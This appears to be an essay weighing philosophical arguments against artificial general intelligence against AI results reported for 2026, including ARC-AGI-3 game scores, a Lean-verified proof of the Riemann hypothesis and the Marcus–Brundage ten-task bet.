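Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend a broader claim from their 2022 book, that no machine will ever have general intelligence. They do not think the mind is anything non-physical. Their argument has four steps:

1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
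3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. Therefore no program can reproduce the behaviour of such a system.

The mathematical part of the argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over a long time in one history equals the average over all possible histories, so a long enough record of the past shows what to expect. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so players who start with $100 have an average of about $13,000 after 100 rounds. But a typical player wins half the rounds and loses half, and ends with

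$100 × (1.5 × 0.6)⁵⁰ = about 52 cents.

A few enormous winners pull up the average.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic too, so the situations a machine meets will always differ from those it was trained on. Low error in training therefore does not guarantee low error later. They are right that there is no guarantee, but a machine may still succeed without one. Doctors who trained before 2020 had no guarantee that their training would help with Covid-19, but much of it did. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of code describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith warn that real complex systems lack this regularity, so their argument depends on how irregular human life is, which non-ergodicity alone does not show.

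They also answer two mathematical arguments for AGI. The first is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. They reply that this doesn't show that training will find the right network, or that intelligent behaviour is a fixed function. The second is that a universal quantum computer could simulate any physical system, including a brain. They reply that this principle is a conjecture, and that nobody could measure the starting state of the roughly 10²⁶ particles involved. These are fair answers to anyone who thinks the two arguments show how to build an AGI. But the second answer concerns what engineers can find out, so it supports a claim about practice more than their book's claim that AGI is "mathematically impossible".

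Step 4 is the weak point, because a machine can match what a system achieves without reproducing the system. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov even though its programmers had no adequate model of his brain. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that chess, unlike life, has fixed rules. But they also accept that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". If a brain can cope with a complex system without an adequate mathematical model of it, as a host does with the guests at a dinner party, then coping does not require such a model.

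Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a computer, unlike a brain, can do only what some model specifies. But the model does not have to represent the brain or everything around it. It only has to produce good enough responses. To rule this out, they would have to show that good responses need a system as complex as the one that produces them in people. They point out that drugs and mental illness badly impair the brain even though they disturb only part of the system. This is evidence about what brains need, and a different kind of system might not need the same things.

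Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will not cope with sequences of tokens (words or parts of words) absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is false. Twenty names have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so almost every shuffled list of twenty names is absent from any training text. Language models can still put such lists in alphabetical order. The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis was also absent from the training text. Landgrebe and Smith may mean situations that differ in kind from anything in training, and they may not have mathematics in mind, since its rules are explicit. They would then need to specify, before the test, which differences count.

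Much of their paper criticises benchmarks. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, after finding that some models could reproduce its solutions from memory, which makes scores too high. OpenAI had also examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct answers, which makes scores too low. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that bad benchmarks do not show that AGI is impossible.

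### Guessing the explanation

In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist and writer Erik Larson bases an argument on the logic of inference. He follows the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in dividing inference into deduction, induction and abduction. A host who knows that an unheated room gets cold, and that the heating has failed, can deduce that the room will get cold. If a guest has arrived late ten times, the host can infer by induction that the guest will be late again. If the host finds a guest sitting at the table in her coat, the guest may be cold, about to leave or hiding a stain, and the host uses abduction to arrive at a plausible explanation.

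Abduction differs from deduction because the explanation may be false even if everything the host knows is true. Larson argues that it also differs from induction, because counting past cases does not supply a new explanation. The host may never have known a guest to hide a stain. In his view, older AI programs relied on deduction, current ones rely on induction, and nobody knows how to turn either into abduction. Ordinary conversation constantly requires abduction, so he expects machines to still fall short of general intelligence even with more data and computing power. The "myth" of his title is that AGI is inevitable, and he doesn't claim to have proved AGI impossible.

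Programs that form hypotheses are much older than Larson's book. DENDRAL, which researchers at Stanford began in the 1960s, proposed molecular structures that would explain readings from a mass spectrometer. Larson can reasonably answer that chemists had given it the rules for generating possible structures. That answer is harder to apply to the document-reading software R3Con, which recognised the corpse at the ship's helm as one of Dracula's victims without a list of explanations to choose from. However, *Dracula* is so famous that the language model's training data may have included descriptions of that death, which makes the evidence weaker.

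Researchers now also build systems to produce new hypotheses in mathematics. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures by Encoding How Theorems Build* (2026) describes agents that propose conjectures and gives detailed instructions for reviewing them. The reviewer judges whether each conjecture is clear, correct, new, difficult and significant. A conjecture fails if it is already known or routine. The instructions give no formula for significance, so Larson could say that the unexplained ability is hidden in the reviewer's judgment. But he argued that machines would lack the ability, whether or not anyone could explain it.

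The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a harder case for him. Lean could verify the proof by deduction, but the rules of deduction are not a guide to which ideas are worth trying. The model found an algorithm that most experts had believed could not exist. The search is easier in mathematics than in explaining a guest's coat, since a program can check each attempt and discard the failures.

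Larson also assumes too quickly that how a system learns determines what it learns to do. Training a language model is inductive, because software adjusts the model to fit a great many examples, but the procedure the model learns may not be inductive. Natural selection, similarly, produced people who reason, although it does not itself reason.

His claim that nobody has a theory of abduction is stronger. One reason may be that the general problem is very hard. The blog post *intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025) summarises work by Patricia Rich and colleagues on how a scientist might infer, from data, what a mind computes. Finding an explanation that fits the data is NP-hard if its length is limited, and no algorithm can do it in every case if there is no limit. These results apply to human scientists as well as machines. Scientists still find good explanations,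 so they must rely on something that works often enough in the cases they meet, and a machine could do the same.

Larson's view would gain support if models kept failing to explain events that nobody has written about, such as a fault in the first engine of its kind.

### How much each argument would rule out

The three arguments differ in scope, even if every step in them is correct.

| Argument | What it would rule out | What it would leave open |
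|---|---|---|
| Van Rooij and colleagues | Any tractable method of learning human-like behaviour from samples of it | Methods that also use other knowledge, such as how the brain works |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Any digital computer, since it runs on a mathematical model | A machine that nobody had to model in order to make |
| Larson | Systems limited to deduction and induction | Systems that also perform abduction, however they acquire it |

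Landgrebe and Smith say that no machine will ever have general intelligence, but their argument is about what mathematics can describe. Farmers bred sheepdogs without a mathematical model of one. If biologists could grow an artificial organism in a similar way, neither this argument nor Jaeger's would apply to it.

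## Which limits predicted by critics have AI systems passed?

Most critics of AI predict that machines will be unable to do some particular thing, without claiming to prove that AI must fail, and some of these predictions are old enough to check. In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus doubted that the chess programs of the day would lead to mastery of the game, but he lost to a newer program in 1967, and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense based on sentences called Winograd schemas. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", for example, the reader has to work out what is too big. By 2019 language models were getting about 90% of these schemas right.

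Neither success did much to settle the dispute over what machines lack. Deep Blue could only play chess, and language models much better than those of 2019 have advised people who wanted to wash their cars to walk to the car wash. In both cases, critics could answer that the machine had passed the test without the ability it was supposed to measure. A test could overcome this objection only if nobody could prepare for it.

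### Games without instructions

François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficient learning, has been trying to write such a test since 2019. The first two versions of his ARC-AGI benchmark consist of coloured-grid puzzles like those Mitchell's group gave to o3, and every puzzle has a different rule. In January 2026, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues concluded in *ARC Prize 2025* that AI models reasoned well only about subjects their training had covered, a limit the researchers did not see in people. They also wrote that machines capable of "highly efficient adaptation to produce paradigm-shifting innovation" were still science fiction.

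ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. It replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. In one game, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols. People can solve every game, but the best AI model at launch scored 0.37%.

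By July the best score was about 30%. In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard setup is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the record when it gets long.

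In the standard setup, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the user chose to have it do. When the software preserved its reasoning, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting. Its main difficulty in the standard setup therefore seems to have been keeping track of what it had already worked out. People would presumably also do worse if they forgot everything between moves except what they had written in a notebook.

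ARC Prize compared Astra with about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient by this measure even after machines could finish the games. Chollet had also expected a leading model to take about a year to master the test, according to a remark quoted in a discussion with intenex on the forum Hacker News. It took less than six months.

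The number of actions is a good measure of how much experience a player needs with a new game. It doesn't measure how much the player thinks between actions or what the player knew beforehand, which for Astra includes a vast amount of text about games.

Astra's notes used a shorthand it invented for each game, such as "retract10 to2", an instruction to change the length of a coloured mechanism. In a further experiment, ARC Prize let it write and run its own programs. For the maze, Astra wrote one program for navigation, then one for combat and one to model the patrols, and it used another to compare its predictions with what happened. Gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI* reports that Gary Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, called this "extraordinarily vindicating". Astra's approach also weakens Dreyfus's objection that a program depends on features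 its programmers chose in advance, because nobody told Astra which features of a game to represent.

The newest leading models do as well or better. GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 99% and 98%. But ARC Prize's *Results* list 19 entries with an ARC-AGI-3 score from July to November 2026, and nine of them are below 10%. Some of these models had done very well on the earlier versions:

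| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September) | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Muse Spark Open (October) | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.4% |

Differences in setup may explain part of the spread. kibae's thread *GPT-6 Astra*, also on Hacker News, includes an estimate that one version of GPT-5.6 would have scored about 30% with the better setup, which is still far below its score on ARC-AGI-2. A model can evidently be very good at finding the rule behind unfamiliar grids but poor at finding the rules of an unfamiliar game, as one would expect if developers improve such skills one at a time.

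ARC Prize regards Astra's result as a major advance but does not call it AGI. It said at launch that mastering the test would not prove AGI, and it points out that the games, unlike the real world, have closed-ended rules and goals. Toby Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means no single test will ever be enough.

The games are small worlds, since somebody specified every rule in advance, but the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Astra's success therefore counts against the claim that a program can only solve a problem someone has already defined for it. It doesn't show what a program would do in what Jaeger and colleagues call a large world, where the rules and goals keep changing.

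### The Riemann hypothesis

AI has advanced even more surprisingly in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede list some results from 2026 in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In September, OpenAI produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. Hundreds of solutions to other open questions followed in October. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes the same day.

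The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each whole number *x* has a probability of 1/ln(*x*) of being prime. This predicts about 78,627 primes up to a million, and there are 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error in predicting the number of primes up to *n* never grows much faster than the square root of *n*, which is 1,000 in this case. Earlier in 2026, AI had proved a weaker limit of roughly *n*^(7/8). For primes up to 10²⁴, the weaker limit allows an error of about 10²¹, while the hypothesis allows about 10¹².

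Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a proof-checking program. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. To make sure that the code proved the right theorem, they also compared it with a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. This last step depended on human interpretation, because Lean can verify that a proof fits a formal statement but not that the statement means what Riemann meant.

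Forecasters also failed to predict this. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that forecasters still expected the proof in 2035 a week before it appeared. Some optimists had expected results too soon. *2025 in AI predictions* records a 60% estimate that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve one of the seven prize problems in 2025. None did, though OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof less than nine months after the deadline.

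### Is mathematics a small world?

Marcus calls the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it means AGI has arrived. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) points out that Alpöge guided the work for months, and that he and Claude relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that many people had spent years building. Doctors and managers have nothing comparable, because no program can certify that a diagnosis or a business plan is correct. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory, a use of "brute force" that did not carry over to much else.

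He is right that mathematics in Lean is a small world. The statement to prove and the permitted steps are fixed in advance, and a program can check whether an attempt has succeeded. But nobody could have found this proof by brute force. If there were only two options for each of the 17 million lines, there would be 2^17,000,000 possible proofs, a number with over five million digits. No computer could examine more than a negligible fraction of them. Alpöge and Claude had to pick out promising steps without first examining all the others. The relevance problem therefore arises in small worlds too, and a machine now helps to solve some very hard cases of it.

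The comparison with Deep Blue also understates how broad these models are, since the same Claude models that people use for ordinary writing and programming do well at ARC-AGI-3.

It is less clear who chose the approach. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he began in an easier setting, then directed the search towards another where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. Critics who say that machines cannot work beyond a given frame can point out that a person supplied much of the frame. Riemann posed the problem, Alpöge decided where to look, and a proof counted as a success if Lean accepted it. Claude's contribution shows that a machine can find something new and important inside such a frame, but not that it would notice if the problem were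 badly chosen.

Yudkowsky, Marcus and Chollet disagree about most other questions in AI, but all three expect current methods to work well where answers can be checked. Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which alarms him because AI research is testable. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on checkable answers would help mathematics more than other fields. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that existing methods could reliably automate a kind of task if the training text covers the subject and something can check the answers. The results in mathematics fit both conditions well. Their remark about science fiction looks less accurate now, although it is too early to say whether the Riemann proof contains a paradigm-shifting idea. As of 22 November, Marcus had not heard of any new technique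 in the proof, and Aaronson expects mathematicians to take years to extract its ideas.

De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should give people understanding, which 17 million lines of code do not. Mathematicians have traditionally expected to grasp why a theorem is true and to be able to check the argument themselves, which is a good reason for them to want a better proof. But the Riemann hypothesis is true even though its proof is hard to read, so anyone who predicted that machines could not help settle it was wrong.

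### Kitchens, freeways and memory

Critics' predictions about the physical world have held up better. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* also reports that definitions of AGI dropped tasks such as making coffee in a stranger's house because robotics advanced so slowly. The results that companies cite for Astra come from tests on a computer, which provide little evidence of whether a robot could find the coffee filters in an unfamiliar kitchen. Household robots are therefore still a good example for critics to use.

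Driving is a harder case for both sides because unplanned situations arise on the road. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. AGI Society lists Waymo's published comparisons among the benchmarks for abilities that don't involve text.

Almost any adult driver would understand what a row of police cars across a freeway means. A driverless car that tried to get around them would be making the kind of mistake Dreyfus expected from systems without background understanding, but it could still be much safer than people on average. Most crashes presumably result from things like speeding, tiredness and phone use, which a machine can avoid without understanding what a police officer wants. A good safety record is therefore little evidence of how well a car would interpret such a scene.

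Lasting learning is another gap. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in 2025, it scored zero for storing long-term memories. *A Bad Definition of AGI* objects that this result was inevitable because the test disabled the external tools that models use to remember things. The ARC-AGI-3 results partly support this objection. Preserving Astra's reasoning raised its score from 62.7% to 99.9% without any change to the model, so a test that removes such support can make a system look much less capable than it is in use.

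Even so, the notes in the standard setup last only as long as one game. A person who has played fifty of these games will probably start the next one with better guesses about what designers tend to do. To show the same kind of learning in a machine, researchers would have to give it a long series of games, let it carry any information from one game to the next, and see whether it needs fewer actions in the last games than in the first. Astra's scores measure only how well it learned within each game.

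### Ten tasks and a bet

The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game. The results are very uneven. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace test, which a system passes by producing something its designers cannot account for. The Lovelace test may be too easy, since designers can't fully account for most of what a neural network produces. Other proposed abilities had not been tested directly on Astra.

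AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with what another has done. A company with ten products that each do one remarkable thing has not thereby built a general machine. OpenAI's proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, came from an unreleased model more capable than Astra, and OpenAI used Astra only to formalise and verify it.

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Miles Brundage describe a bet that allows for this. The systems may be adapted somewhat to each of the ten tasks, but they cannot be ten completely separate systems. If AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel of judges will decide, and a task counts if a system could do it at reasonable expense, even if nobody has tried.

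| Task | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including the jokes and plot twists | No clear result |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | No clear result |
| Write engaging, accurate obituaries of newspaper quality | No clear result |
| Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Close, but ARC-AGI-3 games are small and turn-based |
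| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | No clear result |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | No clear result; the Riemann code had an expert guide |
| Write prize-winning books, both fiction and non-fiction | Unmet |
| Write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar | Unmet |
| Make a Nobel-level discovery with little human help | Disputable, since Alpöge guided the Riemann proof |
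| Convert published proofs into a form a computer can check | Close, but the bet requires 20 successes out of 20 |

In September 2026, gleem quoted Marcus as writing that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He had also predicted in 2025 that no single system would manage more than four by the end of that year, and by his own strict count he was right. However, Astra's performance in unfamiliar games and the computer-checked proofs of autumn 2026 are strong evidence that two of the tasks are at least within reach. Several of the others would be easy to test, for example by showing a model a film on the day it opens and asking it to explain the jokes.

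### When is a new test fair?

Defenders of AI complain that critics change their standards once AI systems meet them, and some critics have clearly been overconfident. ARC Prize tested o3 in April 2025, and *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* presented the low score as evidence that AGI was not near. The post predicted that models would probably be better in two years, "but only somewhat". By September 2026, the best score on that test was 95%. The post could still be right that AGI is more than five years away, but a critic who used the 3% score as evidence against AGI should treat the 95% score as some evidence for it.

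People often make the same complaint about the ten tasks. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues that they shift the goal from AGI towards superintelligence, and a reader made much the same point under the original bet. Marcus and Brundage describe four of the tasks as within the reach of ordinary adults, two as requiring an expert, and four as testing the limits of the most capable people. A machine that could do everything an ordinary adult or a typical expert can do would therefore complete six, too few to win the bet. But Marcus did not raise the standard after seeing the results. He published the tasks in 2024 with an opponent's agreement, and then made the mathematical one easier when the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it.

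A better sign that critics have moved the goalposts is that they cannot say what was wrong with the old test. Pfungst could explain what Clever Hans had been doing instead of arithmetic, and he based his new experiments on that explanation. ARC Prize can similarly name abilities that ARC-AGI-2 did not test, such as exploring and finding a goal, and it built a new test that ordinary people could pass and the best models of March 2026 could not. A critic who says only that the machine "doesn't really understand" has not identified a fault in the test and could say the same after any result.

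The criteria for AGI have also changed in ways that favour machines. When researchers stopped requiring AGI to make coffee or fix a car, they removed the tasks at which machines were doing worst. Marcus and Brundage left physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, out of their bet, partly so that it wouldn't depend on unpredictable advances in hardware. That was sensible for a bet, but a machine could meet its terms without showing that it can do such tasks.

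ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it has tried to measure what still separates AI from that standard. For its next tests, it is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. Few people could pass a test of either, so an AI's failure would no longer show that it lacks an ability ordinary people have.
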